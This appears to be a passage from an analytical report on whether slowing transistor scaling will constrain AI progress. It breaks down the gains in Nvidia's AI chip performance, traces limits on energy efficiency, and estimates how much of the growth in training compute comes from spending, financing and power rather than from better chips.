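By 2018 there was serious doubt that shrinking transistors beyond 7 nm would be profitable. GlobalFoundries, which had already skipped 10 nm because it expected the process to disappoint, abandoned 7 nm. Thompson and Spanuth put "the End of Moore's Law" in the title of their paper that year. In 2020, Leiserson and colleagues wrote that miniaturisation was "running out of steam", and Shalf (2024) was still showing their summary to supercomputer designers in *Modular Chiplet Opportunities for HPC*.

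Shrinking continued past 7 nm, and TSMC has since brought three further generations into volume production. Those who doubted that shrinking would make transistors much cheaper were largely right, but they could not easily have foreseen that some customers would pay for denser chips anyway. Bajarin thinks that without AI, rising costs would have limited progress at the leading edge much more severely.

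### Which slowdown is the best guide

The change from bipolar to CMOS is the most hopeful precedent but also the least applicable. IBM lost two-thirds of its processor speed in the switch but regained it in three years, because other markets had already made CMOS cheap and it was improving faster than bipolar. No comparable replacement for CMOS exists today. If one does appear, it may well be slower at first, as IBM's was, and AI companies with large stocks of older chips could face the losses that Wiener predicted for mainframe owners.

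The years after 2004 are a reasonable guide to how long it takes to rewrite software and redesign chips, but they probably make a halt in transistor growth look easier to overcome than it would be, because some of the progress in those years relied on extra transistors. Intel's processors relied on them less than GPUs did. The Core 2 Duo had at most about a quarter more transistors than Intel's first dual-core chip, yet each of its cores was much faster than a Pentium 4, even at a lower clock speed. But that gain came largely from abandoning a design built for clock speeds that Intel never reached, which it could do only once. Nvidia's 15-fold increase in arithmetic units between 2008 and 2016 took about 11 times as many transistors.

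Intel's delay is a guide to what happens when one manufacturer fails, and a poor one for a limit that all of them reach.

The flat cost of transistors since 28 nm and the stall in SRAM scaling are closer to what AI would face. In both cases designers lost an improvement they had relied on, and no new technology replaced it. They waited, made better use of the transistors they had, moved memory to older processes and bought more silicon, and computing per dollar still rose steeply. But logic kept getting denser and more efficient throughout. If that stopped as well, designers could still improve their circuits, and old factories would get cheaper to run once their equipment was paid off. Spending on wafers and electricity would then rise almost in proportion to the computing gained by adding silicon.

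## Where the gains of AI chips came from and how much is left

Between 2012 and 2022, Nvidia's leading data-centre chips became about a thousand times as fast at running neural networks, although transistors had almost stopped getting cheaper. Designers achieved most of this speedup by getting more useful arithmetic out of each transistor. They have nearly exhausted some ways of doing that, but memory, packaging and software can still improve.

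### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken the gain in chip speed down into factors. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compared the K20X of 2012, which did 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100 of 2022, which does 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200, which does 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | H100 to B200 |
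|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | × 16 | × 32 | × 2 |
| Instructions that do more work | × 12.5 | × 12.5 | × 1 |
| Manufacturing | × 2.5 | × 3 | × 1.2 |
| Skipping zeros | × 2 | × 2 | × 1 |
| Twice as much silicon | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| All factors multiplied | × 1,000 | × 4,800 | × 4.8 |

Multiplying the factors gives results close to the actual ratios between the chips' speeds. From the H100 to the B200, using numbers with fewer bits doubled the speed, and adding a second piece of silicon doubled it again. Everything else combined contributed a factor of only about 1.2.

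Better instructions can make AI chips only a little more efficient. A basic GPU instruction multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. In Dally's figures, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching the instruction and its numbers takes about 30, so 95% of the energy is overhead. Tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, have the same overhead per instruction but use 110 to 160 picojoules for arithmetic, so overhead is only 16% to 21% of the total. Removing all the remaining overhead would make these instructions at most 1.3 times as efficient.

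Skipping zeros, which engineers call sparsity, speeds up only networks with zeros in the right places. Nvidia's chips can double their speed if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so developers must first prune the network to fit that pattern. The H100's top 8-bit speed is 4,000 trillion operations a second on a pruned network and 2,000 trillion on an unpruned one. Dally hopes to skip more zeros, including those among the numbers that pass between layers.

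His breakdown probably understates manufacturing's contribution. In Epoch AI's database, the H100 does 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, 17 times as many as the K20X. Shorter numbers, tensor cores and skipped zeros can't explain that increase. Nvidia had room for the extra circuits because the transistor count rose from about 7 billion to 80 billion. That growth supplied about one of the three tenfold steps that make up the thousandfold gain.

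The list also has no entry for power. Dally puts the efficiency gain from the K20X to the B200 at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the speed gain, so the newer chip uses about four times as much power.

### Separating transistors from design

In 2019 Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, estimated how much specialised chips could still improve once transistors stopped improving. They treated each improvement as the product of two parts:

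total gain = gain from transistors × gain from design

To estimate how much of the gain came from transistors, they collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. They used these to work out how many transistors fit in a given area at each process node, and how many can run at once within a power limit. In their model, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times as much work as a 25-square-millimetre chip at 45 nm, but an 800-watt limit reduces this to about 300 times. They attributed the rest of the gain to design, which here includes software and algorithms.

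Bitcoin-mining chips, for example, became 510 times as fast per unit of area in less than four years. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of only 1.7 for better design. The table gives results for four types of chip, and its Bitcoin figures cover a slightly larger set of chips. FPGAs are chips whose circuits the customer can rewire.

| Type of chip | Gain in speed | Part due to design | Further gain projected at 5 nm |
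|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest | 3 to 130-fold |
| GPUs running games | 13 to 16-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5-fold |
| FPGAs running image-recognition networks | 9 to 24-fold | up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4-fold |
| Bitcoin-mining chips | about 600-fold | about 2 | 2 to 20-fold |

A value below 1 means that a chip improved less than its transistors did. Design helped most with neural networks, which were still a new application. According to the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, it helped so little with Bitcoin because every miner repeats one fixed function by brute force, so designers soon ran out of ways to improve the circuit. Matrix multiplication is almost as fixed, but neural networks can tolerate numbers with fewer bits and missing weights, while a Bitcoin calculation must be exact.

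The projections are a poor guide to the AI chips that followed, because they covered FPGAs and AI developers mostly used GPUs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected FPGAs at 5 nm to run image-recognition networks at 3.0 to 4.6 trillion operations a second at most. Nvidia's V100 GPU had reached 125 trillion in 2017, and the H100, made on a process closely related to 5 nm, does more than 400 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the higher projection. Fuchs and Wentzlaff did find that switching to a new type of chip brings a large one-time gain.

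A simple version of their method shows the same pattern in Nvidia's chips. The next table compares speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, so shorter number formats cannot affect the result.

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Billion transistors | Speed per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 21.1 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 310 | 54.2 | 5.7 |
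| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 80 | 12.4 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 208 | 12.0 |

The V100, the first chip with tensor cores, did four times as much work per transistor as the P100. Over the next seven years, speed rose another 20-fold, mostly because chips had ten times as many transistors. Speed per transistor only doubled, and part of that came from faster clocks.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, was due in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it trains with 4-bit numbers at 35,000 trillion operations a second, 3.5 times as fast as the GB200. According to Hashrate Index, it has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as the GB200, so operations per second per transistor have roughly doubled again. This gain is larger than Fuchs and Wentzlaff's study would suggest for a maturing technology, but it applies only to the 4-bit format.

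### Shorter numbers

A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. For memory and addition, size and energy use grow only in proportion to the number of bits, so halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed in practice instead of quadrupling it. The B200, for example, does 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 20,000 trillion 4-bit ones.

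A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, far too few to represent all of a network's weights directly. Engineers therefore divide the weights into blocks of 16 to 64 and give each block its own scale factor, so that a block of tiny weights and a block of large ones can use the same 16 codes for different ranges. With one 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, each weight takes 4.5 bits on average. Supporting this method added only 0.8% to the energy use of a test chip that Nvidia built.

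Designers can also reduce rounding error by changing how the 16 values are spaced. With evenly spaced whole numbers, the largest error is 33%, because 1.5 has to round to 1 or 2. If each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, the largest error falls to 9%. Dally favours this logarithmic spacing, which also turns multiplication into addition.

Number formats can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. At the current rate, this would make chips at most four times as fast, and only if the networks still worked well. If a 2-bit network needed twice as many weights to match a 4-bit one, it would gain nothing. Dettmers stopped working on number formats in August 2024, partly because he thought the research was reaching diminishing returns.

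### Memory bandwidth

Fetching a number takes much less energy if it is stored near the arithmetic circuits. According to Dally, fetching a 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from a separate memory chip, 50 from a large memory on the same chip and 5 from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits. A 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han therefore advise designers to treat arithmetic as using almost no energy and distant memory as using a lot.

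Memory also limits speed, especially when a trained model writes text. To produce each token, a word or part of a word, the chip has to read every weight it uses. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. A version of the H100 that can read 3.4 terabytes a second can read all those weights about 49 times a second, so it produces at most 49 tokens a second for a single user. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the chip does 6.8 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of its 8-bit peak.

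If 100 users are waiting, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them, which raises utilisation to at most 34%. It would take nearly 300 users to keep the arithmetic circuits fully busy, and in practice the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. With 4-bit weights, the chip reads half as much data as with 8-bit weights and can serve a single user twice as fast.

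For several years, chips' arithmetic speed grew faster than their memory bandwidth. Between the P100 and the H100, 16-bit speed rose 47-fold while bandwidth rose less than fivefold, so a program had to use each number it loaded from memory about ten times as often to keep the chip busy. From the H100 to the B200, bandwidth more than doubled to 8 terabytes a second, growing nearly as fast as arithmetic speed. Rubin has 22 terabytes a second, 2.75 times the B200's bandwidth.

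Dettmers lists high-bandwidth memory among the one-time gains. It was a new feature only once, but manufacturers have kept improving it. Rubin's bandwidth is 30 times that of the P100, or about 40% growth a year over ten years, which is evidence against calling the gain one-time. Buyers pay for that improvement, though, and it depends on memory manufacturers whose products are scarce in 2026.

### Larger packages and linked racks

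Rubin, like the B200, joins two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, will have four dies and do 100,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to Lockwood. That is twice Rubin's speed with twice as many dies, so the speed per die is unchanged.

Fast links between GPUs reduce the time they spend waiting for one another. Dally estimated that storing GPT-4's weights took 20 GPUs of the H100's generation, but an H100 server has only eight. These GPUs exchange data roughly nine times as fast within a server as between servers, so splitting a model across servers slows it down. The GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links and can hold the whole model.

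The rack's 72 GPUs have exactly 72 times the peak speed of one GPU, so the rack's benefit comes from higher utilisation. Rubin keeps the same number of GPUs per rack and doubles the speed of the links, and Nvidia plans to connect 576 dies in one Rubin Ultra system. Dettmers expected such gains to run out in 2026 or 2027, but Nvidia plans at least one large step at the end of that period.

### How much of a chip AI actually uses

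The training of DeepSeek-V3 shows how to calculate utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that does useful work. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for China with the same peak speed in matrix arithmetic. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so utilisation was about 35%.

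However, DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, and the chip's peak speed for those is twice as high. Against that peak, utilisation was about 17%, close to the 20% in Together AI's summary of Fu's essay. The calculation leaves out some smaller operations, so both percentages are slightly too low. A lab that switches to shorter numbers can train faster and still report lower utilisation, because the peak rises more than the actual speed.

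Software improvements on existing chips give a better idea of how much capacity engineers can recover. Dally reports that new software made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on MLPerf, the standard AI speed tests, within two and a half years. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been at first. If both figures come from the same test, new hardware contributed a factor of 2.7, slightly more than the 2.5 from software.

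*MLPerf Power* (2024) reports a 32-fold increase in MLPerf performance since 2018. The peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chip rose only about eightfold from the V100 to the H100, so better software, lower-precision numbers and larger machines must explain the rest. MLPerf's training tests measure how quickly a system finishes and don't account for its cost.

### Recent chips compared

The table compares Nvidia's H100 and GB200 with Google's TPU v6e at 16-bit arithmetic. The performance-per-dollar figures come from Epoch AI, which uses the H100's 2025 price as its baseline. The other two prices follow from those figures.

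| | H100 | GB200 (one GPU) | TPU v6e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second | 990 | 2,500 | 920 |
| Power | 700 watts | up to 1,200 watts | no official figure |
| Trillion operations per joule | 1.4 | 2.1 | unknown |
| Price or cost | $26,000 | about $37,000 | about $4,100 |
| Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Silicon area | 814 mm² | about 1,630 mm² | no official figure |
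| Trillion operations per second per mm² | 1.2 | 1.5 | unknown |

The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but mostly because it is twice as big, if we assume that each of its two dies is as large as the H100's. On that assumption, it is about 26% faster per unit of area. It also does nearly 50% more work per joule.

The TPU's price advantage is partly an accounting effect, because Epoch AI compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners for TPUs with what customers pay Nvidia for GPUs, which includes Nvidia's large profit. An outside buyer would probably pay much more than $4,100 for a TPU. Still, the comparison suggests that stronger competition could make AI computing considerably cheaper without any technical progress.

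Power comparisons also depend on what they include. A server with eight H100s uses up to 11.3 kilowatts, or about 1,400 watts per GPU, twice what the chip and its memory use alone. NVIDIA advertises ten times as many tokens per megawatt for a Rubin server as for a B200 server, measured on one language model. That figure combines the effects of arithmetic, memory, links and software, so a buyer running a different model may see a much smaller gain.

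### Trends in price and energy efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't count as a gain.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to the GB200 and its successor, the GB300. Over such a short period, the average growth rate depends heavily on when the product cycle started and ended.

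Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI found in 2024 that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, and an earlier Epoch AI study found a doubling every 2.1 years, or 39% a year. The estimates use different methods. For example, Epoch AI's series for leading data-centre GPUs includes part of the server's price, while the 49% figure covers only the accelerators and gives more weight to those that sold well.

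Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years. The gain from the H100 to the GB200 was smaller, with efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rising nearly 50% over two years. The power needed to train the leading models has grown faster than either rate, doubling every year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

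### The physical limit

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient ordinary digital chips could ever become. They added the energy of switching transistors to that of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (E × N) + (C × L × W × V²)

Here E is the energy of one switch and N is the number of switches. C is the wire's capacitance per unit length, L the average wire length, W the number of wires and V the voltage. Leakage, which helped end the rise in clock speeds, hardly matters in this calculation because newer transistor designs have greatly reduced it.

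Nobody knows how low these quantities can go, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range and calculated the result for many random combinations. For instance, the number of switches per 4-bit operation ranges from 30 to 3,000, and the voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which they convert to about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation.

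If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips will take about 16 years from the H100's launch, until around 2038, to become 200 times as efficient. But that 200-fold gain is an upper limit, and manufacturers may stop well below it. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. If wires shorten in proportion and the voltage falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts, the energy needed to charge the wires drops by about 42%, making that part of the chip only 1.7 times as efficient.

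Better design would have to supply most of the rest. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for a 16-bit multiplication as a bare multiplier needs. Some of the extra transistors are necessary for control circuits and memory.

Running chips more slowly can also save energy. Nvidia's small test chip did 95.6 trillion operations per joule at 0.46 volts, nearly five times the B200's peak efficiency when the B200 uses 4-bit numbers and skips zeros. But the test chip's clock ranges from 152 MHz at low voltage to 1,760 MHz at high voltage. A company running such chips at their most efficient setting might need more than ten times as much silicon to match their speed at high voltage.

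Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the cost of its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If chips became free but no more energy-efficient, the total cost of buying and powering one would fall to about a tenth, and further savings would have to come from using less energy or paying less for it.

### Did performance per dollar peak in 2018?

Dettmers's claim that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 is nearly right for one kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation. How much more performance that money buys depends on the number format.

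| Measure | Gain in speed, P100 to GB300 | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | about 120-fold | about 22-fold |
| Speed multiplied by number of bits | about 200-fold | about 37-fold |

Data-centre GPUs have barely become cheaper for 32-bit work, because Nvidia used the chip space for tensor cores. Gaming cards improved more. The GTX 1080 Ti (2017) and the RTX 3080 (2020) both launched at $699, but the newer card does 2.7 times as many 32-bit operations per second. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* charts the best 32-bit performance per dollar at each date and finds the steepest rise after 2017.

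But 32-bit speed is a poor measure of what AI companies buy. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts it but notes that training usually relies on faster, shorter number formats. With Epoch AI's adjustment for the number of bits, performance per dollar rose about tenfold from the P100 to the A100 of 2020, or nearly 80% a year. From the A100 to the GB300 it rose 3.6-fold, or about 27% a year. Growth slowed after the jump that tensor cores brought, but performance per dollar kept rising.

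Dettmers is closer to the truth about where the later gains came from. The GB300 has nearly four times as many transistors as the A100 but costs more than three times as much, so the number of transistors per dollar rose only about 15%. Almost all of the improvement came from each transistor doing three times as much work. Faster clocks and better circuits roughly doubled the work per transistor at 16 bits, and the GB300's extra speed at 4 bits accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5.

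## How much of the growth in AI compute came from spending

In recent years, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought roughly 30% to 50% more computing power each year, while the compute used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Better chips account for only a small part of that growth. Most of the rest came from developers spending more to use more chips and run them for longer.

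### Training compute before and after the stall

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many operations it took to train more than 100 milestone AI systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute grew much faster after clock speeds stalled than before.

| Systems | Number | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
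| Ordinary, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Largest, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |

Until about 2010, training compute grew at nearly the pace of Moore's law, as one would expect if computers improved and research budgets stayed about the same. Growth accelerated as deep learning took off and researchers moved to GPUs. The hardware stall may still have slowed AI research between 2004 and 2010, but the data include only 19 systems over 58 years, which is too few to tell.

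The trend for the largest models is also uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues decided partly by eye which models belonged to it, and warn that its slower growth may be noise. Earlier estimates varied even more. Amodei and Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. Lyzhov later found that growth had almost stopped, because GPT-3 in 2020 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Both estimates used small samples in which a few huge models had a large effect.

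Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the estimate for the past year is based on very little data.

Training compute grew at the same rate, fivefold a year, over the longer period of nearly 13 years from AlexNet to Grok 4. In Epoch AI's database, training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2012, and training Grok 4 took about a billion times as many. By Dally's figures, Nvidia's leading chip became about 5,000 times as fast between 2012 and 2024, so more chips and longer training runs account for a factor of at least 200,000.

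### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

The compute used in a training run is the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the length of the run, adjusted for how busy the chips are. Epoch AI estimated how fast each of the first three has grown among leading models since 2018.

| Source | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
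| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |

Because the three factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms. A factor that grew 1.41-fold a year, for example, has a share of about 27%. The three rates together give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one factor or another. Utilisation also seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have estimates.

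Over shorter periods, extra chips can account for even more of the growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about 21% more powerful.

Longer training runs cannot keep supplying a third of the growth. A developer who starts a long run is committed to the chips and methods available at the start, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose a run must finish by a certain date, and chips and algorithms together become g times as good each year. The best length is then 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI puts chip progress at 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic progress at threefold, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. Its central estimate is that leading models will reach that limit in May 2027, though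 it could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. To keep compute growing as fast after that, developers would have to add chips more quickly.

### Separating money from chip progress

The split above understates the role of money, because faster chips also cost more. To isolate spending, one has to divide the growth in compute by the growth in performance per dollar. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, do this in a paper on whether developers with small budgets can catch up:

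growth in spending = 5 / 1.4 = 3.57-fold a year

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 79% of the growth and better hardware for 21%. Gundlach and colleagues take the fivefold figure from Sevilla and colleagues, but the doubling time in that paper implies 4.3-fold growth. Using 4.3 lowers the growth in spending to 3.1-fold, but its share falls only to 77%.

Epoch AI's direct estimate is that training costs now rise 3.5-fold a year, almost exactly what the division gives. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 2.9. They counted staff, electricity and the part of the hardware's value used up in training. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year over the same period, spending supplied about 61% of the growth. Their period includes the years when tensor cores were raising performance per dollar by nearly 80% a year,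 which probably explains part of the difference between the two estimates. Spending has therefore supplied roughly three-fifths to four-fifths of the growth in training compute, and the higher figure fits recent years better.

### If chips stopped improving

To show how much a halt in chip progress would matter, the table uses the same numbers to give how long training compute would take to grow 100-fold.

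| Growth in spending per year | Chips improve 1.4-fold a year | Chips stop improving | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.57-fold | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 9 months |
| 1.5-fold | 6.2 years | 11.4 years | 5 years |
| None | 13.7 years | never | – |

Five years without chip progress, which otherwise adds a factor of 1.4 a year, would reduce a developer's compute by a factor of 5.4 (1.4⁵), whatever its budget. A developer whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year can make up for that in 16 months, while one whose spending grows 1.5-fold a year needs more than four years. Chip progress accounts for 21% of the first developer's compute growth and 45% of the second's.

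This treats spending and chip progress as independent, which they probably aren't. Developers might spend more to compensate if chips stopped improving, or spend less if new models cost too much for the revenue they bring in.

The AI industry as a whole is already closer to the slow case than the leading labs are. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending (on buildings and equipment) by about 70% a year. With performance per dollar growing 49% a year, that buys 2.5 times as much computing power as the year before (1.7 × 1.49), which matches Epoch AI's growth figure for all AI chips sold. On these numbers, better chips account for about 43% of the industry's growth.

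Leading labs have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

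### How long spending can keep growing

In a 2022 report cited by Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn and Musser judged the growth in training compute unsustainable and suggested that a slowdown might already have begun. But compute kept growing about fivefold a year, at least until Grok 4.

The sums are now much larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, nearly three times as much as in 2024, and all four plan to spend more in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to increase their spending by 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). The 2027 increase, equivalent to 1.6-fold growth, is close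 to the 1.5-fold case in the table above.

Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading labs can no longer increase their share of this spending, quadrupling their compute each year would require total spending to grow 2.7-fold a year, even with performance per dollar rising 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion, spending would reach about $7 trillion in two years and $20 trillion in three. Without better chips, it would reach $16 trillion in two years. Neither path is possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Spending could grow 60% a year for longer, but in five years it would still reach about a tenth of today's world output.

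#### Cash and borrowing

The cloud companies used to pay for their investments comfortably out of profits. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Meanwhile, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service rose 48%. But investors have become less patient, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after it reported its results.

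Companies that have spent their cash have to borrow. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready.

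The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that it makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. The Bank also thinks AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates, which would make new data centres more expensive. It does not predict a crash, and it expects AI companies to need more financing in 2027.

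Existing commitments make a sudden fall in spending less likely in the short run. Alphabet alone has agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, including equipment and energy. But if AI revenue disappoints, the same commitments will make losses larger.

#### Power and construction

Fattorini and colleagues estimate that electricity makes up 2% to 6% of the cost of training. A lab could therefore afford to pay much more for it, but may not be able to get enough. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company has forecast internally that it will have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

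Chip progress is also more important than the cost calculations imply, because it saves power. Without the 40% yearly gain in chips' energy efficiency, the power needed to train the leading models would have grown 2.8-fold a year instead of doubling. Builders would have struggled to supply it. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year.

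A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and chip factories usually take longer. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Money committed today therefore cannot add much to next year's supply of chips. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data centre capacity.

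When supply can't keep up with demand, part of any increase in spending pays for higher prices instead of more compute. Epoch AI reported in May that the cost of renting a GPU for an hour had risen by about 30% in 2026. A lab that triples its budget while rents rise 30% gets only about 2.3 times as many GPU-hours.

### If chips stay useful for longer

One advantage of slower progress is that existing chips would keep their value. If efficiency is improving by 40% a year, a six-year-old chip does about an eighth as much work per unit of electricity as a new one, so a company short of power gains a lot by replacing it. If efficiency stopped improving, the company could keep the old chip until it broke.

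This would make compute cheaper to rent. Suppose performance per dollar rises 1.4-fold a year and rents fall to match. A chip that lasts six years then earns about three times its first-year rent over its life. If progress stopped and rents stayed level, it would earn six times. Ignoring interest and electricity, the owner could recover the purchase price while charging half as much in the first year. A lab with a fixed budget could rent twice as many chips, once enough were available. This one-time gain would offset about two years of lost chip progress (1.4² = 1.96).

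The effect on company accounts would be different. Firms spread the cost of a server over its expected life, which Alphabet generally puts at six years. In the third quarter Alphabet spent up to $33 billion on servers and networking equipment. That adds $5.6 billion a year to its costs over six years, or $3.7 billion a year over nine, although the cash paid is the same. The six-year schedule would also become more realistic. In the rental example with progress, a chip earns 73% of its lifetime income in the first three years, but its owner writes off only half its cost in that time.

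The amount that longer chip lifetimes would add to the world's stock of AI chips depends on how fast purchases are growing. The table shows the stock's total computing power as a multiple of the computing power buyers added in the latest year.

| Yearly growth in computing power purchased | Chips last 6 years | Chips last 9 years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.66 | 1.67 | under 1% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 2.9 | 7% |
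| None | 6 | 9 | 50% |

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, old chips add little to the total, because buyers bought far fewer of them than they buy now. Longer chip lifetimes become important only once purchases level off.

The stock of AI compute would keep growing even if annual purchases stopped rising and chips stopped improving. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year until then, the stock would grow by about 60% in the first year and reach 3.6 times its original size after five. If chips were kept in use for nine years, it would reach 5.4 times its original size after eight. A single training run might benefit less than these totals suggest, because older chips in scattered data centres are harder to combine.

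Old chips are already holding their value well. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's older Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But chips were still improving at the time, so the high price reflects scarce supply and is little evidence of how slower progress would affect the value of old chips.

Slower chip progress would also make longer training runs worthwhile. If algorithms improved threefold a year and chips did not improve at all, the best length for a run would rise from 8.6 months to 10.9. The extra time would give each run 27% more compute, which is less than one year of chip progress used to provide.

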